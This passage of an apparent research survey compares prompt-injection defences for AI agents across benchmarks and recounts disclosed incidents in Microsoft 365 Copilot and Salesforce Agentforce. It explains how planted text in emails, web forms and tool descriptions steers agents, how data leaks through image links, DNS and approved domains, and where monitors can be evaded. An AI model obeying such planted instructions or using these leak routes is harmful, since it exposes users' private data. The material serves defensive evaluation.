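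Progent's advantage also disappeared on AgentDyn, the later benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the more successful of the two attacks worked in 15.2% of cases against Progent and 14.8% against PIGuard. The agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks with Progent, but 43.3% with ROPE, which let 2.9% of attacks succeed. Tracking where an argument came from may suit these tasks better than predicting which calls they will need.

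Some of the results probably understate what an attacker could do. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a different supporting model from the one used in the final test, so they describe those figures as lower bounds. They also required every reported attack to be new, even if an existing one worked better, which is why some of the adapted figures are below the static ones. Several of the researchers helped develop PIGuard, DRIFT or ROPE, so they had a stake in both kinds of defence.

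### Unequal effort

Detectors have faced much harder attacks than monitors. Nasr and colleagues ran large-scale searches and a prize competition, but only against defences that work on the text or the model. Monitors have faced one hand-written attack from Narisetty and colleagues, six rounds of AutoDojo and some small tests by their own developers, such as the one on PACE. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a system that isolates untrusted text and passes on only structured results. When its developers used adaptive attacks, the attack success rate rose from 0.78% to at most 2.06%, compared with 30.66% for an undefended agent.

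The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly change the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks without a monitor, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A monitor that compares a recipient with a fixed list will return the same result on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but one that relies on a language model to write its rules or assess risk may not.

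Existing attack methods may also be poorly suited to attacking monitors. An automated search for attack text is guided by partial successes, and there may be few of these if a monitor blocks every attempt. The search may then fail even though the policy allows a harmful action. An attacker who knew the policy could look for that action directly.

In the fairer test that Narisetty and colleagues describe, the attacker would know the policy and could try to make untrusted data appear trusted, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, or extract information through side channels. Their own experiment covered only part of this, with one hand-written text aimed at the model that updates Progent's policy. They identify the next step as an attack that uses only the tools the policy already allows.

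## How much useful work does each approach cost?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a light bulb from an online shop. The checkout page displays "Please log in first". The agent logs in, and the shop emails a one-time password, which the agent has to find in the inbox and enter before it can pay. The user mentioned neither step, and both come from a third party, but the agent can't buy the bulb without completing them.

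A detector that looks for instructions in tool results will find a genuine one on the checkout page, and may delete it or stop the task. A monitor that set the agent's permissions from the user's request may let the agent search, fill a basket and pay, but not open the inbox. In both cases the user doesn't get the bulb. Defences therefore reduce useful work most when the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. Whether the agent should take that step depends on where the instruction appears as well as how it is worded, because the same sentence deserves more trust in the shop's own checkout form than in a customer review.

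### AgentDyn

Most benchmarks barely measure how much useful work a defence prevents. *AgentDyn* (February 2026) counts only six tasks, out of AgentDojo's 97, in which the agent has to revise its plan as it works. *Trident* (2026) counts 20, apparently using a broader definition. In the other tasks, a model can predict the whole sequence of calls from the request, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to that sequence. AgentDojo also contains few useful instructions from third parties, so a detector loses little by treating every third-party instruction as an attack.

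The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. Each task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction it encounters along the way. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20. Combining the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an advertising banner on a web page.

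The researchers tested ten defences, and the table shows eight of them. The agent is GPT-4o in every row except the last. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to follow the user's request and ignore instructions in outside data.

| Defence | Type | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
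| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | Enforcement | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Enforcement | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Enforcement | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Enforcement with a detector | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Trained model | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The low attack success rates for CaMeL, Protect AI, PIGuard and Progent are poor evidence of security, because an agent that gives up at the second step never reaches the step where the attack would have worked. DRIFT is the only defence in the table that kept attack success below 2% while letting the agent complete a substantial number of tasks, and even then the agent completed only about half as many as it did without a defence.

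PromptGuard 2 rarely interfered with clean runs, but when it detects an injection, it discards the entire tool result, including whatever the agent needed from it. Even correct detections therefore reduced utility, which fell from 60% to 21% under attack.

The two defences missing from the table only reword or mark up the prompt. They left utility almost unchanged but let 28% and 31% of attacks succeed. Meta SecAlign had the best balance between utility and security, although its attack success rate was more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo.

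Detection may still work on such tasks. *AgentWatcher* (April 2026) describes a newer detector that stopped every attack on AgentDyn, and an agent using it completed 48% of the tasks when not under attack. That test used the same fixed attack, so it doesn't show how well the detector would handle an attacker who adapts.

### Why a fixed plan fails

Tool Filter has a model read the user's request at the start, choose the tools the task will need and remove the rest. For the light bulb, that model would probably keep the shopping tools and remove the one that reads email. CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, so the program contains no step for a password that nobody has asked for yet. Progent can change its rules during the run, but *AgentDyn* reports that it struggled to assign permissions across so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly every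 useful tool.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to plan these tasks in advance. In runs without attacks, a plan for the whole task was effective only 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the model. Predicting which tools the agent might use at the next step worked 59% to 72% of the time. ActGuard uses these predictions to decide when to investigate, not which tools to allow. If the agent picks an unexpected tool, the system searches earlier tool results for the text responsible, and a second model decides whether that text is malicious. ActGuard is therefore a detector, but it doesn't have to judge every instruction the agent reads.

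CaMeL's fixed plan explains only part of its difficulty. *Trident* tested CaMeL on ReplanInject, another benchmark of this type, where part of the plan depends on untrusted content in 43 of the 45 tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

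### DRIFT

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, start from a plan but allow it to change. Their system works like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the request into a short sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for the arguments of each.
2. The system compares every proposed call with this plan and allows calls that match.
3. If a call departs from the plan but only reads data, the system allows it.
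4. If the call would change something or contact a third party, a model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it does, the system adds the call to the plan.
5. If it does not, the system asks the user.
6. After each call, another model removes any instruction in the result that conflicts with the request.

Opening the inbox to find the shop's password only reads data, so DRIFT allows it. Logging in does more than read, so a model has to classify it as part of buying the bulb. Because step 6 is a detector, DRIFT can also address planted text that affects only the agent's answer.

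Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Version | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, and detector | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Detector only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

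The fixed plan lowered utility by 20 percentage points. Allowing changes to the plan recovered 15 of those points but let more attacks succeed, and adding the detector then stopped most of those attacks. The fixed plan did about as well as the changeable one on tasks of one or two steps, but much worse on tasks of three or more. Most AgentDyn tasks are much longer than that, which helps explain why DRIFT lost so much more utility on that benchmark.

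### Limits of the AgentDyn results

The main AgentDyn results come from older models, because newer ones were probably trained on the benchmark's single attack template. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no defence, only five of the 560 attacks succeeded. DRIFT reduced that to one, but the number of tasks completed without attacks fell from 43 to 17 out of 60. That is a large loss of useful work for four fewer successful attacks, but the attack is too weak to show how much protection DRIFT can provide. The researchers' adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the undefended Sonnet 4.5 only to 3%. Attackers who can keep trying have succeeded far more often against recent models, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show.

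The researchers also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. DRIFT's own evaluation likewise counts a question to the user as a refusal. But several monitors are supposed to ask the user when a task needs a step that the user did not foresee. Three of AgentDyn's six developers also helped build both DRIFT and PIGuard, which is a possible conflict of interest.

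*Trident* shows how much user approval can matter. In its ReplanInject tests, it evaluates FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables, both with and without the option of asking the user for approval. It also evaluates Trident, a new system whose planning model never reads untrusted text. The planning model can only ask another model questions about that text and receive answers from a fixed list. A third model writes the permissions from trusted information alone. In the table, a simulated user approves every request.

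| Defence | Utility under attack, GPT-4.1 | Attack succeeds, GPT-4.1 | Utility under attack, Sonnet 4.5 | Attack succeeds, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident, with approvals | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

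With approvals, FIDES went from nearly useless to the most useful system in the Sonnet test, and users received 1.2 to 1.5 approval requests per run. When the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack succeeded against FIDES or Trident. Real users will fall somewhere between these two extremes.

Trident still completes considerably less work than an undefended agent. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, it completed 61% of runs, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent. On the 18 tasks where the actions to take depend on a document's contents, it completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model.

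Trident also limits how many bits of information the planning model may receive from untrusted text. If the limit is b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. The median ReplanInject run used at least 24 bits, enough for nearly 17 million courses of action, so the limit gives little protection by itself. In a replay of the GPT-4.1 runs, tightening the limits to 32 bits for each of two kinds of information reduced utility under attack from 54% to 49%, but reduced attack success only from 4.1% to 3.1%.

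### SARA

SARA, the monitor described in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, does not need a plan. It lets the agent read everything and records suggestions from outside content separately from what authorised steps have established.

The first record comes from a model called the Action Probe. It reads each tool result without seeing the user's request and checks whether the text alone would prompt a particular tool call. If so, SARA stores the tool, the argument and the value. The probe doesn't judge whether the text is hostile, so it records harmless instructions like "Please log in first" along with any attack. An entry doesn't block any calls, but it makes SARA fully review every later call that has side effects, as well as some reads.

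The second record contains calls that SARA allowed and that ran successfully, with their results. It lets the agent use values the user could not have known, such as an order number. Some of these results count only as data, so they can fill in an argument but cannot establish a new recipient, permission or amount.

A reviewed call c has to pass three tests:

Authorised(c) = Goal(c) and Chain(c) and Arguments(c)

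The goal test checks the call against the contract that SARA derived from the user's request. The chain test checks that everything the call depends on came from earlier authorised steps. The argument test requires each value to have acceptable support from the user, the second record or a harmless default. If a value first appeared in outside content as part of a proposed action, appearing later in the second record cannot give it authority.

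In the light-bulb task, logging in would probably pass, because it serves the purchase and follows from opening the checkout page. A planted request to pay a different account should fail the argument test.

The researchers tested SARA with four fixed wordings of each attack:

| Model and benchmark | Utility, no attack: without / with SARA | Utility under attack: without / with SARA | Attack succeeds: without / with SARA |
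|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% / 66.7% | 56.0% / 63.4% | 15.8% / 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% / 56.0% | 54.6% / 54.9% | 16.1% / 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% / 81.2% | 57.4% / 77.3% | 33.3% / 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% / 67.1% | 58.8% / 64.9% | 30.9% / 0.63% |

Attack success stayed at or below 0.63% in all four settings, and utility under attack never fell. But the AgentDyn rows probably overstate SARA's performance. They cover 141 tasks and 5,202 attacks, far more than the 60 tasks and 560 attacks in the original benchmark. AgentDyn's software also includes AgentDojo's four suites, so these rows seem to pool the two benchmarks. CaMeL's results in the same test are consistent with this, since subtracting its AgentDojo successes leaves almost none for the dynamic tasks.

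The same subtraction gives a rough estimate for SARA on the dynamic tasks alone. Utility under attack falls from about 52% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini and from about 62% to 39% with Gemini, while attack success remains below 1%. By this estimate, SARA keeps roughly two-thirds of the agent's useful work. DRIFT kept about half in the original AgentDyn tests, though on a different set of cases.

Removing only SARA's record of authorised steps reduced utility under attack by 10 points on AgentDojo and 13 on the larger set, with almost no change in security. Removing only its record of suggested actions raised attack success to between 3.0% and 3.4%. When only the argument test was prevented from blocking calls, the agent completed slightly more tasks, but about 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

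Language models make most of these judgements, so SARA lacks the certainty of a program that checks a recipient against a list. The probe is the most exposed part because it reads the attacker's text. If it finds no suggested action anywhere in a run, SARA skips the full review and lets calls through. A missed suggestion could be worse than having no probe, because the version tested without one still reviewed every call with side effects. The probe has an easier task than a detector, and a false alarm only triggers a review. But an attacker who adapted to SARA would presumably target the probe, and the tests included no such attacker.

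The SARA paper also reports its own tests of the rival systems. AIRGuard, for example, let 13.3% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, barely fewer than with no defence. It had done much better in the AIRGuard paper, which used other benchmarks.

### Model calls and delay

Three of these studies measured token use or price on AgentDojo. The table gives each defence's figure as a multiple of the undefended agent's. The first column shows total tokens in runs without attacks, from Li and colleagues. The second shows input tokens under attack, from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*. The third shows the price of a run with GPT-4.1, from *Trident*.

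| Defence | Total tokens | Input tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI (detector) | 3.1 | – | – |
| MELON (detector) | – | 1.3 | – |
| Tool Filter | 0.6 | – | – |
| AIRGuard | – | 1.2 | – |
| ClawGuard | – | 1.4 | – |
| SARA | – | 1.9 | – |
| DRIFT | 2.9 | – | – |
| Progent | 3.2 | – | 2.3 |
| FIDES | – | – | 2.1 |
| CaMeL | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Trident | – | – | 9.9 |

CaMeL's overhead ranges from 2.1 to 7.4, so small differences between columns mean little. Token counts can also be misleading, because a small classifier uses far less compute per token than a large model. Tool Filter uses fewer tokens than no defence because the agent doesn't have to read the descriptions of dozens of tools.

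SARA's overhead grows with the task. On the larger test set, it used 2.2 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent, and total model calls per task rose from 5.6 to 11.5. Most of the extra calls were SARA's own checks. The rest came from the agent, which has to try another approach after a refusal.

A system that fails early can look cheap per run. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, CaMeL cost 6 cents per run and Trident cost 10 cents. But dividing these costs by utility under attack gives about 64 cents per completed task for CaMeL and 19 cents for Trident.

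Checking the rules takes up little of the running time. In Trident, the monitor and the tools together took less than 6% of a run's time, while writing the policy took about 16% and the planning model about 60%. An average run lasted 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. A monitor with short rules would avoid most of this delay, but a person would have to write them by hand.

### Integration and policy upkeep

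SARA is harder to install than a detector because it needs the user's request and the tool descriptions, and it must sit between the agent and its tools to stop calls. It does not need access to the model's reasoning. CaMeL and Trident replace the agent's normal loop, so a company would have to rebuild an existing agent around them. Trident also uses manually written forms for common questions about untrusted text, such as those about an invoice's details.

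Someone has to write a monitor's policies to match the agent's tools, and rewrite them when the tools change. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each suite. A detector's operator may also have to reset its threshold when the agent starts reading a new kind of text.

Even a carefully written rule can block legitimate actions and still allow harmful ones. CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's banking tool requires the recipient of a payment to come from the user's prompt. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that this blocks legitimate payments when the agent has to look up the recipient, and that planted text could still lead the agent to pay too much.

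Some of this work may be avoidable. *Trident* replaced its hand-written base policies with generic ones that allowed every read and required specific permission or approval for every change. Utility under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%. With every request approved, attack success rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. The user also had to answer slightly more requests, 1.07 per attacked run instead of 0.91, because the hand-written policies had refused some calls automatically.

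## Which attacks get past a monitor that works as designed?

A monitor can apply a sensible policy to every call it receives and still let an attacker succeed. The case for checking tool calls depends on five assumptions, each of which fails in some ordinary situations. They are that the policy can cover whatever makes an action harmful, that harm requires a tool call, that the user's request limits what the agent may do, that the monitor observes every effect, and that text marked as trusted comes from someone trustworthy.

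### Permitted actions with false contents

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three suppliers' bids and save the comparison in a shared file. One bid contains planted text that makes the agent double a rival's price in the comparison. The agent reads the bids and writes to the correct file, as the user asked, so the monitor allows every call. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the false pressure reading got past the strongest monitor in the same way.

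A policy can specify the file and the operation, but usually not the correct contents, because the user has asked the agent to find them. A program can protect a value like a pressure reading by copying it straight from the sensor's output into the report, so the model can't change it. But prices scattered through three differently formatted documents need a model to read them, and that model may follow the planted text.

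Narisetty and colleagues argue that an attacker facing a deterministic check must either reach the goal through actions the policy already permits or subvert something other than a model. A permitted action with false contents is an example of the first approach. A detector could help here by removing the instruction planted in a bid before the agent reads it.

### Harm without a tool call

When the user only wants a comparison in the chat window, an attack can distort the answer without making a harmful tool call that a monitor could refuse, as with the supplier ranking in the AIRGuard tests. CaMeL's goals explicitly exclude this kind of harm. Narisetty and colleagues expect this gap to grow as people act on more of the text that agents write.

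A false answer can also lead to an authorised action later. If planted text makes the agent report that a supplier has changed its bank account, the user may believe it and ask the agent to pay the new account. The user's own request then contains the attacker's account number. ToolFence and SARA both accept values from that request, so the account number would not cause either one to block the payment.

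A detector could remove the planted text before the agent answers, but it may miss text that looks like an ordinary notice about new bank details.

### Authority delegated to a document

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file or carry out the steps in a colleague's note, untrusted text has to determine an action with real consequences.

Let D be the set of tool calls that some version of the document could justify under the user's request. A monitor that enforces the request faithfully has to allow every call in D. An attacker who can edit the document therefore succeeds whenever D contains a harmful call. The size of D depends on the request:

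- "Pay the bill in this file" allows one payment of any amount to any account.
- "Pay this month's electricity bill, up to £200" allows one payment of at most £200, and only to the electricity company if the monitor already has its account number.
- "Do everything on this to-do list" allows almost anything the agent's tools can do.

In banking tests by Garby and colleagues, Randori and CaMeL without its policy checks both failed on AgentDojo tasks where the user's request left the decision to a file. Their designs differ, but both failed because they use the user's request to determine what the agent may do. More accurate tracking would not have helped Randori, since the payment details came from the file the user had named, and an agent that paid the attacker was following the request literally.

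To tell a forged bill from a genuine one, a monitor needs information from outside the file, such as whether strangers can edit it, whether a known sender signed it, or whether the user has paid this account before. RTBAS and CaMeL ask the user instead, but Narisetty and colleagues object that the attacker can then try to deceive the user. They think the deepest open problem in the field is working out which of these tasks can be secured.

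Detectors can do poorly on such tasks, as PIGuard did in the AutoDojo tests, because a genuine to-do list also consists of instructions. They are more likely to catch a planted item that is out of place, like a password-change request in an electricity bill. A forged bill with a different account number may contain nothing unusual for them to detect.

### Effects the monitor cannot observe

When an agent runs a script, the monitor receives a single call, no matter how many actions the script performs. Two of the AgentTrap attacks that Qin and colleagues describe in detail used helper scripts that appeared to serve the user's task. One script added a slide to a presentation but also inserted a hidden note. The other packaged a skill for distribution, but first removed the safety rules from a file of standing instructions for the agent.

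MELON let both scripts run, and both caused damage. ARGUS also let them run, although the packaging script stopped with an error. AIRGuard blocked them because the agent's permissions covered reading, writing and replying, but not running code, so the block did not depend on what the scripts contained. But the agent then reported that it could not complete the user's presentation task.

An operator can check a script's effects as they happen by running it in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that controls which files and network addresses a program can reach. Qin and colleagues also suggest letting a script change only a copy of the user's files until someone checks the result. These measures would stop a script from uploading a folder to a stranger. They might not stop the hidden note, because the script was supposed to change the presentation.

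A tool that runs on another company's server is harder to control. If an agent sends a contract to an online translation service, the monitor can check the request and the reply, but not whether the service keeps a copy. The operator can only limit what the agent sends. Detection has a similar limit, because a detector can examine a script before it runs but not code on a server the operator cannot access.

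The program that displays an agent's answer can also leak data. If the answer includes an image stored on another server, the user's browser requests the image automatically, and the address it requests can contain private data. The agent has only written text, so a monitor that checks tool calls can't block the request. The designer has to anticipate this route, as well as leaks through control flow and timing.

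### Text with the wrong trust label

Most monitors trust the user's message, so if a user pastes in a paragraph from a web page, the monitor treats any instruction in it as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues consider everything else in these systems to depend on how labels are first assigned, and found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. Detection could help if the harness scans pasted text separately. Scanning the whole message is less promising, because users' messages normally contain instructions.

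Tool descriptions raise the same problem. Many agents load tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, and each tool comes with a description of how to use it. The harness puts these descriptions in the prompt, often with the same authority as the developer's instructions. An attacker who publishes a calculator tool could write in its description that the agent must open a private file before each calculation. The agent may open the file even if it never uses the calculator.

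A monitor can still stop the resulting call if its policy doesn't come from the tool descriptions. ToolFence, for example, stopped most such attacks in the MCPTox benchmark. But Conseca gives the tool documentation to the model that writes its policy, and SARA's design assumes that attackers cannot alter tool definitions. A poisoned description could therefore weaken the policy as well as mislead the agent.

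In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) tested detectors on 377 poisoned tool descriptions and 126 harmless ones. Their own method uses a language model to summarise what a tool's code does, then checks whether the description asks for anything the code does not do.

| Detector | Poisoned descriptions missed | Harmless descriptions flagged |
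|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel, smaller version | 65.3% | 14.3% |
| DataSentinel, larger version | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to find injections | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Comparison with the code, using Qwen3-14B | 3.5% | 12.7% |

The detectors that read only the description either missed most of the attacks or flagged nearly everything. An instruction such as "always call this tool first" could be legitimate advice or an attack, and a detector that also reads the tool's code can compare the two. The advantage depends on the model, and a detector using the older Vicuna-7B to make the comparison missed 98% of the poisoned descriptions.

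The comparison would wrongly flag about four of every thirty harmless tools. That may be tolerable, because an operator checks each tool when installing it rather than each time the agent reads something. Many of the false alarms came from benchmark tools whose code only simulated the described behaviour, so real tools might cause fewer. But the operator has to repeat the check whenever a description changes.

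The method also needs the tool's source code, which remote servers generally do not provide. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has changed only the description. An attacker who also controls the code could add misleading comments to it, or write a harmful tool and describe it accurately, so that the description and code match.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack (CVE-2025-32711) in *EchoLeak*. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions planted in it and write an answer that leaked data as soon as the chat window displayed it. SC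 Media lists Outlook email, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats among the data at risk.

Microsoft had both a detector and restrictions on where data could go, and all of them failed:

- A classifier scanned incoming content for injections, but it missed this email, which read like an ordinary business request to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
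- A list of permitted sites controlled where the chat window could load images from. It blocked the attacker's server, but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service passed the data on.

Checking Copilot's tool calls against the employee's permissions would probably not have prevented the leak. Copilot searched only material that the employee was allowed to read. It could not send email, and the data leaked through the display of its answer.

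Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format in question from outside content. The patches also reportedly let organisations limit Copilot's use of messages from outsiders. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the vulnerability in the wild.

A year later, the security company Varonis found a related problem in Copilot's enterprise search, CVE-2026-42824. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes the attack, which required an employee to click a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link contained the attacker's instruction, and Copilot treated it as the employee's own search request. This is a labelling failure like the one with pasted text. The attacker could obtain emails, including security codes, meeting details and company files.

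Varonis mentions no injection detector, and one that scanned only emails and documents would have found nothing. Microsoft's safeguard turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so by then it had already requested the image. The list of permitted image sources again blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed all of Bing, including an image-search service that fetches addresses users supply.

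Microsoft patched its servers, although Varonis does not say what the patch changed. Song and colleagues cite the case as an example of attacks that leaked private mailbox data and caused real-world harm. But ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the case as a research demonstration, with no reports of active exploitation.

### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

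Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce agents read and act on those records. Companies can put a form on their website that saves anyone's enquiry as a record. In 2025 the security company Noma found that text planted in such a form could make an agent look up confidential sales leads and send them out in a request for an image. Noma called the vulnerability ForcedLeak.

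Salesforce kept a list of domains its pages could connect to. One of them had expired and anyone could buy it, according to Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce users. A buyer could have sent stolen data there without being blocked by the list. The list worked as written, but it no longer matched what Salesforce had meant to allow.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), released patches to stop its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce's injection detection may not have been active, since the security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector discussed earlier, describes it as an optional beta setting.

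A month before the disclosure, Salesforce had also begun requiring a person to confirm certain Agentforce actions as a precaution against prompt injection. Its *Security Advisories* names actions such as cancelling an order and resetting a password. ForcedLeak used none of the named actions, since the agent only had to read records and produce an answer. The advisories do not mention ForcedLeak, so they do not show whether anyone exploited it.

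Researchers got past the new restriction on addresses after about a year. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs again planted text through a public enquiry form, in an attack they called SalesBleed. Salesforce's control removed untrusted links from the agent's output, but the attack still leaked data through DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

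In the demonstration, the attack took company names and deal sizes. The agent's query tool could also have reached accounts and contacts in a typical installation. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce had fixed the gap in its link removal by 18 August. Poireault mentions no victims and no injection detector. Zenity warns that the same risk exists in any agent that reads outsiders' submissions, has access to sensitive data and displays links or images.

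### Evidence of harm to users

None of these four cases has a confirmed victim, but that is limited evidence that nobody was harmed, because a victim might not notice the attack. In EchoLeak, for example, the employee would have seen at most a broken image or link.

In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three similar methods, together called ReLeak, as a campaign to steal data from victims. The earlier Copilot cases had no known exploitation, but this description is a reason not to assume the same of ReLeak.

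### Permission lists that allow too much

The principle behind the lists in these products was sound. An agent that has read private data should be able to send it only to approved destinations, whatever instructions a planted email contains. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the lists included services that would pass data on to anyone. The ForcedLeak list included a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled. In SalesBleed, the control covered links, but the data left by another route.

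Atlassian has had the same problem as Microsoft and Salesforce. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how the Rovo assistant leaked project tickets and internal documents despite organisation-level controls on web search.

Approving domains is a poor way to control where data ends up. The Microsoft lists allowed the browser to contact Bing or Teams, which then passed the data to the attacker. This is another case of the confused deputy, because an approved service acted for someone who was not approved. Varonis therefore recommends treating every approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaks.

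A narrower rule could restrict who receives an answer based on the data used to write it. Under the confidentiality check in FIDES, an answer drawn from an employee's mailbox could go only to people allowed to read that mail. In principle, this would have blocked the image requests even to an approved domain, provided that the monitor covered the display of answers and the labels were correct. Nobody has tested this on the products involved.

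These incidents show that whoever maintains a permission list has to know what each approved service does with the data it receives, and has to notice when a domain changes hands. They cannot show how often permission lists fail, because security companies, many of which sell protection against these attacks, publish the ones that work, while blocked attacks rarely make the news.

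## How are detection, enforcement, model training and human approval combined in practice?

Companies that sell agents usually use both detection and enforcement. They train the model to resist injections, scan what it reads, restrict what it can do, and ask the user to approve some of the remaining actions, so an attack has to get past every layer.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 items that contain an injection. A detector misses 10% of them, so 100 reach the model. The model obeys 20% of those and proposes 20 harmful calls. A monitor admits 5% of the calls, and one attack succeeds:

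1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 1

None of these layers is especially good, but together they stop 999 attacks out of 1,000.

A persistent attacker can change the first two numbers by rewording the text until the detector misses it and the model obeys it. In the worst case both factors rise to one:

1,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 50

Only the monitor's limit remains. Without a monitor, all 1,000 attacks would succeed.

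The 5% is a share of the attacks in one particular test. If the monitor admits those calls because its policy has no rule about the contents of a report, an attacker who discovers this can send only attacks on reports, and all 1,000 will get through. The monitor then limits only the kind of harm, so the attacker can falsify a report but still can't make a payment. A monitor that relies on a language model's judgement may not guarantee even this limit.

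False positives also accumulate across layers. If three layers each independently block 5% of legitimate tasks, the agent can complete at most 86% of the tasks it would otherwise have finished.

### Are the layers independent?

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate holds for the attacks that got past the earlier layers. Developers usually measure each layer separately, but the items a detector misses are probably subtler, and the model may obey more of them. If it obeyed 80% of the 100 missed items instead of 20%, four attacks would succeed instead of one.

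A test of Claude models suggests that this happens. Anthropic reported the test in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published alongside the new model. The security-testing company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan ran the test with and without Anthropic's *probes*, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. All four models in the table used extended reasoning.

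| Model | Attempts that succeed, no probes | Attempts that succeed, with probes | Second figure as a share of the first | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% | 35 of 40 |

The probes removed four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. If the probes and the models failed independently, the share in the fourth column would be roughly the same in every row. One explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the attacks that the probes are good at finding. The probes may also work differently with each model, so this isn't conclusive. Either way, applying the probes' effect on Opus 5 to Sonnet 5's 19.5% would predict an attack success rate of about 4%, a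 quarter of the real one.

The last column shows the results against a persistent attacker. The probes made attacks on Opus 5 much less likely to work, but Shade still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts.

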